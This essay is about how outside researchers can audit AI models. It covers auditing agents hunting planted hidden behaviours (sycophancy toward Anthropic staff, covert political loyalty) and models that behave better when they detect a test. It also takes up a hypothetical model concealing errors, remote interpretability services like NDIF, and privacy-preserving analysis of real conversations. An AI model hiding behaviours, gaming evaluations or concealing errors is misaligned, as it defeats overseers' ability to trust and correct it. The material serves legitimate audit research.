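The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and made no difference or did harm on others. One such tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% and did not need access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied fragments of text, which the target model then continued without the usual chat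 format.

One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. By following up this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it.

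This is the best evidence so far against assuming that deeper access gives better answers. However, the result partly reflects the agent used as the investigator. The agent often ignored a tool or misread its output, and a human expert or a stronger agent might get more out of activations. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that they planted each behaviour with narrow training, which may make it easier to find than one that develops on its own. On the hardest quarter of the models to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

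Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. None of the five prompting techniques they tried detected this loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. An AI monitor that rated samples of the training data did pick out the planted examples, though less precisely as they became rarer. This check doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it might work less well on a developer's full training data, which would be vastly larger.

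### One question at each level

Some models behave better in tests than in ordinary use because something in the input marks it as a test. Such a model could pass every safety test and still cause harm. In 2025, Apollo raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving this way when it showed low rates of deception in Apollo's evaluation. Apollo had had access to the model for less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues.

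Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newly deployed model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Charnock and colleagues don't work through this question, so the entries below are inferred from what each access level permits, not from experimental results.

| Access | What she could try | What she could establish | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Set the same task twice, worded once as an exam and once as ordinary work | Whether the wording changes the behaviour | Why it changes, and whether the model treats the "ordinary" version as a test too |
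| AL1 | Read the raw chain of thought, turn filters off, repeat the task on checkpoints | Whether the model writes about being tested, when the difference arose, and whether a filter causes it | Whether the model recognises tests without writing about it |
| AL2 | Measure output probabilities; fine-tune on a few examples of the behaviour that is missing in tests | Small differences that sampling would miss, and whether the model is capable of the behaviour | Whether it would show the behaviour without the extra training |
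| AL3 | Train a probe for signs that the model recognises a test, suppress that signal and run the same prompt again | Whether the signal affects the behaviour | Whether the probe found the right signal, and how often this matters in real use |
| Deployment data (in none of the levels) | Compare tests with real conversations about similar tasks | Whether test results hold in real use | Why they differ, if they do |

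Only the AL3 experiment tests the cause directly, because it changes the suspected signal while keeping the prompt the same. It depends on a probe the researcher has good reason to trust. Taylor's auditors had a probe that was right about Cedar, but they set it aside, and they would have needed more time to check what it was reacting to. A researcher with standing access could do those checks before anyone needed the answer.

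The last row of the table matters because all the other experiments are tests. Even if the researcher makes her prompts look ordinary, the model may detect a difference from real use that she has missed. Records of real use avoid this problem. Charnock and colleagues left them out of the three levels, probably because the levels are mainly for evaluations before release, when few such records exist.

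### Is good black-box testing enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box testing works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the model behaves the same way when it is being tested, and whether it does is the question in the table. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

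The public interface is enough to answer many safety questions. A researcher can use it to find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or whether a known trick still gets past its safeguards. One reproducible example shows that either can happen. These tests should include the filters, because the public uses the model with the filters on.

The public interface is much less useful for showing that a behaviour is absent, explaining where it came from, or measuring how often it occurs among real users. AuditBench doesn't change this, because its best tools, though technically black-box, control the model's input in ways that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, and the most successful one still failed in 42% of runs.

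The claim that black-box testing suffices is therefore a more convincing argument against demanding full access to a model's internals than for limiting researchers to public access. In 2024 Kembery and colleagues wrote that evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access was generally lacking. More evidence exists now, but nearly all of it comes from open models in which researchers planted the flaw. Nobody knows how well these results apply to flaws that arise on their own in a frontier model, where access to internals could matter more.

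Based on current evidence, the university group with a suspicion about GPT-5.6 Sol should first ask for the training records, checkpoints, raw chain of thought and permission to fine-tune. If these showed that the model conceals errors but not what triggers the concealment, the group would also want the model's activations.

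## How can researchers run experiments inside a model they do not hold?

To read a model's activations, a researcher normally has to run the model herself, which requires a copy of the weights and a lot of expensive hardware. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service from Northeastern University in the United States, removes both requirements. It keeps large models running on shared machines. Researchers send it the code for their experiments over the internet and, as with OpenSAFELY, get back only the results.

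Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, a free extension of PyTorch, which is a widely used Python library for building neural networks. NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so researchers can't use it to study the internals of a closed one. But it shows that remote experiments on a model's internals are practical, and a developer could use the same design for a closed model.

### One experiment, step by step

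*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that uses Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. When the model reads "The Louvre is located in the city of", it continues with "Paris". A researcher might want to know where in the model the information about the city is located.

She runs a second prompt alongside the first, "The Colosseum is located in the city of". At layer 5 she takes the activation at the last token of "Colosseum" and writes it over the activation at the last token of "Louvre":

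$$h^{(5)}_{\text{Louvre}} \leftarrow h^{(5)}_{\text{Colosseum}}$$

Here $h^{(5)}$ is the list of numbers that layer 5 passes on for a token. The later layers then run as usual, and the model continues the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

Researchers call this technique activation patching. The prompt hasn't changed, so the new answer must come from the copied activation. By layer 5, the activation at that position therefore contains enough information to determine the city. But it might contain only the landmark's identity, with later layers supplying the city, so the experiment doesn't show that layer 5 stores the fact. To narrow this down, the researcher would repeat the patch at other layers and tokens.

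With NNsight, the patch itself takes one line of code. The researcher writes it inside a special block, using what looks like ordinary PyTorch. Before the code runs, NNsight records each operation and builds what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention graph.

They start from the model's own computation, which they treat as a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two kinds of connection join them. "Getters" carry a value from the model into the experiment, and "setters" carry a value from the experiment back into the model:

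$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

In the Louvre example, a getter reads the Colosseum activation and a setter writes it into the other prompt. The combined graph can't contain loops. For instance, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 can't start until layer 5 has finished.

The researcher can check her code on her own computer before sending anything. NNsight downloads an outline of the model that gives the size and type of each part but contains no weights. It can use this outline to catch errors such as lists of numbers with mismatched lengths. Like a test with OpenSAFELY's dummy data, the check shows only that the code should run.

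To run the experiment on NDIF, she adds the setting `remote=True`. NNsight turns the graph into text and sends it to NDIF's server, which queues it for the right model. The largest models don't fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs them, so NDIF splits their weights over many. Each part of the model receives the whole experiment. If the experiment needs an activation spread over several GPUs, NDIF joins the pieces, applies the change and splits the result again.

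The server returns only the values the researcher marks with `.save()`. She could save every activation in the layer or just the word "Rome". Doing the calculations on the server and saving only the answer is usually faster, because activations are large.

The same method works for much larger experiments. Researchers can compute gradients, train a probe on the server, or fine-tune a model by training a small add-on to it. NDIF therefore offers the fine-tuning of AL2 and the activations and gradients of AL3, two of the access levels described in the previous section. It can't offer the records included in those levels, such as details of the training data, unless the model's developer has published them.

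### How well it performs

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same experiments on a high-performance computer reserved for one researcher. They measured how long each took to get a model ready and how long each then took to patch a batch of 32 prompts.

| Model | Where it ran | Getting the model ready | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reserved computer | 6.0 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
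| Llama-3.1-8B | NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 1.00 second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reserved computer | 43.6 seconds | 1.99 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | NDIF | 0.7 seconds | 2.37 seconds |

NDIF saves time because its models are already loaded. Patching was slower on NDIF, both in this test and in tests of all eight sizes of another model family. At these speeds, someone running the 70B model on a reserved computer would finish before an NDIF user if the job took more than about 114 batches. For most researchers, the bigger advantage of NDIF is that they don't need such a computer.

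The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' machines. The two were about equally fast when users only wanted the model's output. NDIF was much faster for patching, because with Petals the activations have to travel to the user's machine and back.

The team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU. The typical waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. In the tested version, users took turns on a shared model. In an emergency, many researchers might want the same model on the same day, so a standing service would need spare capacity or a rule for who goes first.

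### The models researchers study

The builders of NDIF wanted to close a gap between the models that exist and the models whose internals researchers study. They examined 184 papers on the internals of open models and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model in a research paper, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

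Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this partly to cost and engineering. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, which requires many GPUs across several machines. But small models are also quicker to experiment on and probably easier to understand, so some researchers may prefer them, and NDIF can't change that. The survey came from people with a service to promote, though they say only that infrastructure "may" explain part of the gap.

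The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, also supported several of the paper's contributors. NDIF runs on Delta, an NSF-funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need to be in education or research and have a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware.

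In April 2026 NDIF's front page listed Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, along with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can request other open models, including training checkpoints. By June the page marked the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and the 405B version and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as "warm". "Warm" presumably means that the model needs time to load, so the largest models may not be available immediately. On the same page, NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. It doesn't give the sizes of the models they studied, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

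### A European copy

A team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany tested whether others could build a system like NDIF. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Deep Inference Fabric, which the team set up as part of a master's programme using NDIF's public code and installation guide. A 70-billion-parameter model took up five of their server's eight GPUs.

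From 12 May to 25 June 2025, 16 researchers from seven European countries used eDIF for free. They mostly patched activations or used the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Use grew to more than 700 requests in one day. Participants rated eDIF 4.2 out of 5 on average for ease of use. The team had picked them from 29 applicants partly for their expertise, so newcomers might have found it harder.

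The pilot also had technical problems. Models sometimes froze or crashed, especially when spread over several GPUs, and large sets of activations were slow to download. Two models couldn't share a GPU, so some memory went unused. The team also tried to run the software on a supercomputer at another university, where jobs had time limits and users couldn't have full control of the machine. They got the core of the software working, but the supercomputer's rules suit occasional large calculations better than a service that must always be available.

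A small university team could therefore copy the basic service within one project. Keeping it reliable seems harder, and reliability would matter more to someone investigating an urgent safety problem than to a participant in a six-week pilot.

### Sharing a model with strangers

Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets its researchers study large models remotely by running any code they like. If several users shared a model, one user's code could damage it or interfere with the others' experiments. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes sharing unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate running copy, which is expensive.

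The NDIF paper describes a system in which users send an intervention graph instead of a program. NNsight builds the graph mainly from PyTorch's 217 basic operations. An experiment changes activations only for its own run, and a user who wants to change the weights works on a copy. Users also need the model provider's permission, which they get through the provider's page on Hugging Face.

According to its documentation, NNsight now extracts the user's own Python code and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. This probably makes experiments easier to write, but a program can do far more than a graph of listed operations, so the server needs stronger barriers around the user's code. There is little to steal from open models, but a gap in those barriers could expose a closed model's weights.

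NDIF also has no counterpart to OpenSAFELY's output checkers and returns whatever the researcher saves, which is reasonable for a model anyone can download. A closed service would need to control what leaves the server, but it could still use NDIF's intervention graphs. Each graph fully describes an experiment and can be stored as text, so the saved graphs would also serve as a log of what each researcher did.

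### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

If open models are similar enough to closed ones, researchers could use NDIF as it is, without needing access to closed models. Capability is one measure of similarity. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

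The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an online forum post, argues that public tests understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The post describes its data as imperfect but the best available with moderate effort.

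NDIF users may face a larger gap than these averages suggest, because the models it advertises are not the best open ones. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek R1 scores about 142 on Epoch's index, which is 16 points below GPT-5.5 and twice the average gap. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores about 152.

Even a small gap in capability wouldn't settle the matter, because two models could get the same score on the index with quite different internal computations.

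Methods seem to carry over fairly well from open models to closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite work that used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable parts, on language models in general. They also cite a study in which Anthropic used the same technique on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. A researcher can therefore develop a technique on an open model with some hope that it will also work on a closed one.

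Exact results transfer much less well. Layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B has no precise equivalent in a model with a different number of layers. A probe that works on one model will usually fail on another, because each model represents information as numbers in its own way. Broader findings fall in between. If many open models gather facts about a landmark at the last token of its name, a closed model built along similar lines may well do the same.

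There is little direct evidence about how often findings from open models hold for closed frontier models. Getting it would require running the same experiments on both, and outsiders can't run them on closed models. Researchers have found attacks on open models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which shows that some weaknesses carry over. This doesn't show that the models have similar internals, since different faults could make two models fail on the same input. If a developer let outsiders repeat even a few well-known open-model experiments on a closed model, researchers would know much better how far open models can substitute for closed ones.

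Safety problems may be especially hard to study this way. Whether a model conceals its errors probably depends a lot on the later stages of training, which differ between developers and even between versions of one model. The closest relative of GPT-5.6 Sol on NDIF's list is gpt-oss-20B, since OpenAI made both. The university group that is suspicious of Sol could use gpt-oss-20B to build and test a probe for concealed errors. But the instructions that Sol left for its future versions came from Sol's own training, so finding no concealment in gpt-oss-20B would be almost no evidence about Sol.

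Open models are also worth studying for their own sake. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that when many applications rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application built on it, and nobody can force users to install a fix. Some of the paper's contributors work for Z.AI, which releases open models, so they are describing a drawback of their own product. An open model can also be dangerous without matching the best closed models. In October 2026 Epoch reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

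### What a developer would have to add

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the lack of closed models a key limitation of NDIF. They encourage companies to support the same interface, which they say is possible without revealing the weights. The claim is plausible, but a developer would have to change several things first.

NNsight is designed for models written in PyTorch, so a developer that uses other software would need to write an adapter. NNsight also gives every user an outline of the model, including the size of each layer, and developers often treat such details as trade secrets. Developers could disclose the outline only to approved researchers, or hide parts of the model behind generic names, though hiding more would rule out more experiments.

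The developer would also have to set computers aside for research. Commercial services gain much of their efficiency by handling many customers' requests in a standard way, and experiments that stop to read or change activations would disrupt this. Researchers would probably need separate running copies of the model, including older versions. For a frontier model this could be expensive, and the developer could otherwise use the same chips to serve paying customers.

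*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes that a network of hosts run the service, some of them neutral third parties with no reason to compete with the companies whose models they hold. Bau, who helped build NDIF, suggests limiting how much data can leave the server and using contracts to forbid users from extracting the weights. He describes the publicly funded NDIF as a pilot for such a network and expects its standards to become the basis for later safety audits.

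A neutral host would prevent the developer from reading every experiment, a benefit Bau doesn't discuss. An experiment on a model's internals can reveal what the researcher suspects, so a developer that ran the server could prepare its reply, or retrain the model, before the researcher had finished. But a neutral host would need its own copy of the weights, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. As a compromise, a developer might agree to keep the model on its own machines while an outside body runs the queue and keeps the logs.

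No developer of a closed frontier model appears to offer outside researchers an interface like this. NDIF's website describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as services that show users only inputs and outputs, which fits the lack of outside white-box tests that Charnock and colleagues reported. Goodfire's work with OpenAI may come closer, but it is an agreement with a single company. Developers have known about the basic technology since at least 2021, when Anthropic's researchers described Garçon. Outsiders lack permission to use something similar and the security measures that would make a developer willing to give it.

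## Can outsiders study real use without reading users' conversations?

Only OpenAI's deployment data could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol hides errors from ten users a day or ten thousand. Outsiders couldn't learn this from the model's internals, even if they studied every part of them.

Most of that data consists of private conversations. Developers have built tools that analyse conversations without anyone reading them, and in 2026 three outside groups used one of these tools for their own studies.

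### What laboratory tests leave out

A laboratory test can show that a model is capable of causing harm, but the failure rate it measures depends on the prompts the tester chose. If a chatbot encourages a delusion in 5 of 100 test conversations, the tester still doesn't know how many real users bring delusions to it.

Real conversations can show how often a problem occurs in actual use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the latter.

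The analysis also showed that software development made up about 40% of the conversations but very little of the risk, so an average over all users would understate how serious the problem is for the people affected.

Deployment data can also show whether a behaviour becomes more common after an update. The developer may change the model and its filters at the same time, and users may respond by asking for different things. Comparing real conversations from before and after the update captures this change in requests, which a laboratory test with fixed prompts misses. Researchers may still struggle to separate the effects of the model, the filters and the users' requests.

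Without such data, people have to guess from what is public. One researcher who collected online posts and articles ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships and personal reflection. Most of the paper's researchers worked at OpenAI, which might prefer a low figure, and nobody outside the company can check it. Even a small share of messages can still come from a great many people.

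### Why developers hold conversations back

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and paste in contracts and source code. As with medical records, removing names doesn't make these conversations safe to share. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) counts information as private if it could identify a single person, a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

European data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so a developer that wants to publish data tries to anonymize it first. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adopts three criteria for anonymity from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer a specific fact about that person, and many raw conversations would fail all three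 criteria.

Anthropic has contracts with some business customers under which it retains none of their data, so outsiders can't study it. The usage figures in the Clio paper exclude team and enterprise customers and API users, as do the studies that outside groups ran in 2026. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded OpenAI's business and education plans. Companies probably use these plans and the API for much of the work in which AI agents act on their systems, so outsiders who get only consumer data may miss some of the most serious failures.

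Users also have expectations about what happens to their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find even automated analysis invasive. Anthropic states in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that it may share aggregate findings with outside audiences, but many users have probably never read that page. OpenAI's researchers respected users' choices by excluding deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. They also excluded banned accounts and users who gave their age as under 18.

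There are good reasons for all of these exclusions, but they limit what researchers can find. A study that excludes minors can't show whether a chatbot harms them, and a study that excludes banned accounts misses many of the people who misused the chatbot.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 and now calls it Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as "What task is the user working on?", and Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. The researcher sees the summaries and the size of each cluster.

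Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. They estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

At first only Anthropic's staff used the tool. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluators at METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the results. Stanford found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, such as legal or financial questions. Oxford studied how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. METR is estimating how much time coding agents save, using conversations from just before and just after the release of a new Claude model. Sampling before and after a release could also show whether a harmful behaviour had become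 more common, though none of the three studies focused mainly on dangerous model behaviour.

The pilot took too long to be useful in an emergency. The partnerships began in February, the conversations came from April and May, and Anthropic published the first results in August, when two of the three groups had not finished their reports. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. They altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mainly those that described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Publishing these could help others do the same, but a safety researcher might have learned more from them than from the rest.

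The results can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The instructions for writing cluster titles also slightly favour titles that describe harm clearly. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories with an option for "nothing notable". Its technical reasons are sound, although the company has an interest in playing down reports of harm.

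Anthropic's staff refine a question over weeks. The outside groups could only practise on WildChat, a public set of conversations, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Oxford lost all its results for one question because Anthropic suspected the question's wording had distorted the tool's output.

Privacy experts at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that its layers of protection could all fail together and reveal a patient's medical history. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack on the live system extremely difficult. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't rule it out, and argue that only a formal guarantee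 would be enough. Kairouz helped design a rival system with such a guarantee.

### Clean rooms and donated conversations

OpenAI's 2025 study used two methods. To find out what people do with ChatGPT, the researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed identifying details and a language model assigned the messages to fixed categories, so no researcher read them.

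To compare users in different jobs, the researchers used employment records that a separate company had assembled from public sources for about 130,000 users. They analysed these in a data clean room, a secure system that lets two parties combine their data without either seeing the other's records. Six of the co-authors had to approve each analysis, and then the data partner had to approve the code. The partner allowed only results that covered at least 100 users, so any occupation with fewer could appear only as part of a larger group.

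Like OpenSAFELY, the clean room takes in approved code and releases only totals, but it protected the employment records and held none of the conversations. A developer could put conversations classified by its software into a clean room and let outsiders submit code. They could then run new analyses without waiting for the developer's staff, though they would still depend on the software to classify the messages correctly.

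Researchers who want to read conversations can use public datasets. WildChat contains conversations that users of a chatbot running on OpenAI's models agreed to share. Anyone can check a claim about WildChat against the text, so the dataset is useful for testing automated methods. But it dates from 2024, so researchers can't use it to study a model from 2026, and its users ask for more casual and creative help than Claude's users do. The public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M contains many conversations in which people were deliberately testing the models' limits.

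Researchers could get newer data by asking survey participants to donate their chat histories, and would then also know who the users were. But people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer, and volunteers may reveal private facts about friends and colleagues who never agreed to it.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is the formal guarantee that critics of Clio want. It adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, $x$ and $x'$, that differ by one record. An analysis $M$ is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $E$,

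$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta$$

A smaller epsilon ($\varepsilon$) means stronger privacy. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for failure, which can be zero for a simple count. If epsilon is 0.5 and delta is zero, adding one record can make any result at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely.

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users had a conversation in which the model concealed an error. Each user can add at most one to the count. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale, $b$, is the most that one user can change the count, divided by epsilon:

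$$b=\frac{1}{0.5}=2$$

The noise is more than $t$ from zero with probability $e^{-t/b}$, so 95% of the time its magnitude is less than about three times the scale, which here is 6.

Suppose the developer counts conversations instead, and one user may contribute up to 20. The scale must then rise to 20 / 0.5 = 40 to protect everything that user did. The table shows the range in which the published figure would fall 95% of the time.

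| | True count of 12,000 | True count of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One contribution per user (scale 2) | 11,994 to 12,006 | 6 to 18 |
| Up to 20 per user (scale 40) | 11,880 to 12,120 | −108 to 132 |

Noise at either scale hardly affects the large count. Noise of scale 2 is already serious for the small count, and noise of scale 40 makes the published figure worthless. If an update doubled the cases from 12 to 24, researchers would probably notice the change with the smaller noise but could not with the larger.

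A developer could avoid the larger noise by making a weaker guarantee that protects single conversations rather than users. Liu and colleagues do this, and call protecting whole users an open problem. With an epsilon of 0.5 per conversation, someone with 20 conversations in the data has an effective epsilon of 10. This raises the limit from 1.65 to about 22,000, which is too high to guarantee much privacy. Researchers and users should therefore ask whether a quoted epsilon applies to each conversation or to each user.

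Repeated questions weaken privacy too. By the simplest rule, the epsilons of separate analyses add up, so ten questions at 0.5 each come to 5. If the developer instead split a total of 0.5 evenly across the ten, each question would get 0.05, and the noise scale for one contribution per user would rise from 2 to 20. This is a problem for standing access, which exists so that researchers can keep asking questions. Someone would have to ration the questions and perhaps reserve part of the total epsilon for emergencies.

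Liu and colleagues applied differential privacy to summaries as well as counts. Their system, Urania, groups conversations roughly as Clio does, but it adds noise to the groups and writes each summary from a list of common keywords. When they tested it on public conversations, tightening the privacy settings reduced the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300 and the share of topics preserved from 72% to 8%. They couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. A language model often preferred Urania's summaries to those of a simplified Clio, but rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average for how well they described the original conversations.

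### The trouble with rare events

Noise and minimum group sizes affect small counts most, and safety researchers often look for rare behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would turn up about 25 times in a sample the size of Stanford's, so a minimum group size of 50 would hide it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is "not useful" for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular software project.

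One way around this is to analyse more conversations, because a rare behaviour can still occur many times in a large sample. At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour found in one in a million would occur about 3,000 times a month, and even noise of scale 40 would barely change that count. Analysing a full day's conversations at Clio's 2024 price would cost about $49,000, which a large developer could afford at least occasionally.

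Automated classifiers make mistakes, which matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day alongside 100 real cases. The total would be almost meaningless, however little noise the developer added. Someone would need to examine a sample of the flagged conversations to find out how often the classifier was wrong.

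Researchers can also count affected users rather than conversations, which brings the noise scale back down to 2. This is the better measure for many safety questions. But a user who had 20 harmful conversations counts the same as a user who had one, so the count would hide a problem that gets worse with heavy use.

Sometimes researchers don't need a count, because one case proves that a deployed model can do something, but somebody has to read that case to confirm it. Anthropic does this internally. When its safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. A small number of authorised employees can then read conversations that appear to break the rules. The company found and banned a network of automated accounts that produced search engine spam this way.

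Developers could allow a few approved outsiders to do the same on the developer's premises, with their output checked before it left. Outsiders read raw agent logs in the Hugging Face investigation, but those logs recorded OpenAI's own agents. Users' conversations are private, and the people who wrote them never expected a stranger to read them. A developer would need a legal basis for giving outsiders access, and probably users' consent. The automated methods can answer many questions about common behaviour without anyone reading a conversation, but someone will usually have to read a few to study rare and serious behaviour.

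### What happened with Facebook's data

Academics have tried before to study a technology company's private data on a large scale. Social Science One, founded by Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, arranged for Facebook to share data on how web links spread on its platform. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the work took twenty months instead of the two they had expected.

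Facebook had agreed to share the data, but it lacked the systems to do so safely, and its departments disagreed. The company had also paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. It argued that European data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission prevented researchers from analysing data about individuals, sometimes even in aggregated form. King and Persily disagreed but acknowledged that they wouldn't be the ones to face the consequences if they were wrong. In 2019, when Facebook still hadn't provided the data, the project's funders threatened to withdraw.

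Differential privacy ended the deadlock because Facebook's lawyers would accept it. King and Persily call it "a technological solution to a political problem". The 2020 dataset covered 38 million links and contained more than 10 trillion numbers, with noise added. *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020) describes the protection as "action-level", meaning it covered single actions, such as a view or a share, rather than everything a user did. King and Persily warned that the noise would make most findings less certain and some questions about small groups impossible to answer. They also published statistical methods to correct for the bias that noise can cause.

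The dataset left out links that people had publicly shared fewer than 100 times, which distorted the results. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative sample of internet users. In the sample, 2.5% of clicks on Facebook links went to fake news, compared with 10% in the dataset. People share fake news publicly more often than other links that get as many views, so more of it passed the threshold. A minimum group size can therefore make a harm look larger or smaller than it is.

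In September 2021 Facebook announced that the American data also contained a serious error. The company had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the United States. Some researchers had been working with the data for about two years. According to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data*, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with Facebook's report on its most popular posts.

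When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to hide something. But researchers who can't see the original records may need luck to catch such a mistake. Giglietto could catch this one only because Facebook had published other figures. An arrangement for AI models should include a routine check, perhaps by an auditor who can compare the data researchers receive with the full records.

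### A legal right to data in Europe

King and Persily wanted governments to require companies to share data and to protect the companies that did. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, now imposes that requirement on very large platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million.

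*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health, minors or mental well-being, and to judge whether the company's countermeasures work. Article 40(12) also covers researchers who haven't been vetted, including those at nonprofits, but only for data that are publicly accessible on the service. Since ChatGPT conversations are normally private, Article 40(12) probably won't help much in studying real use.

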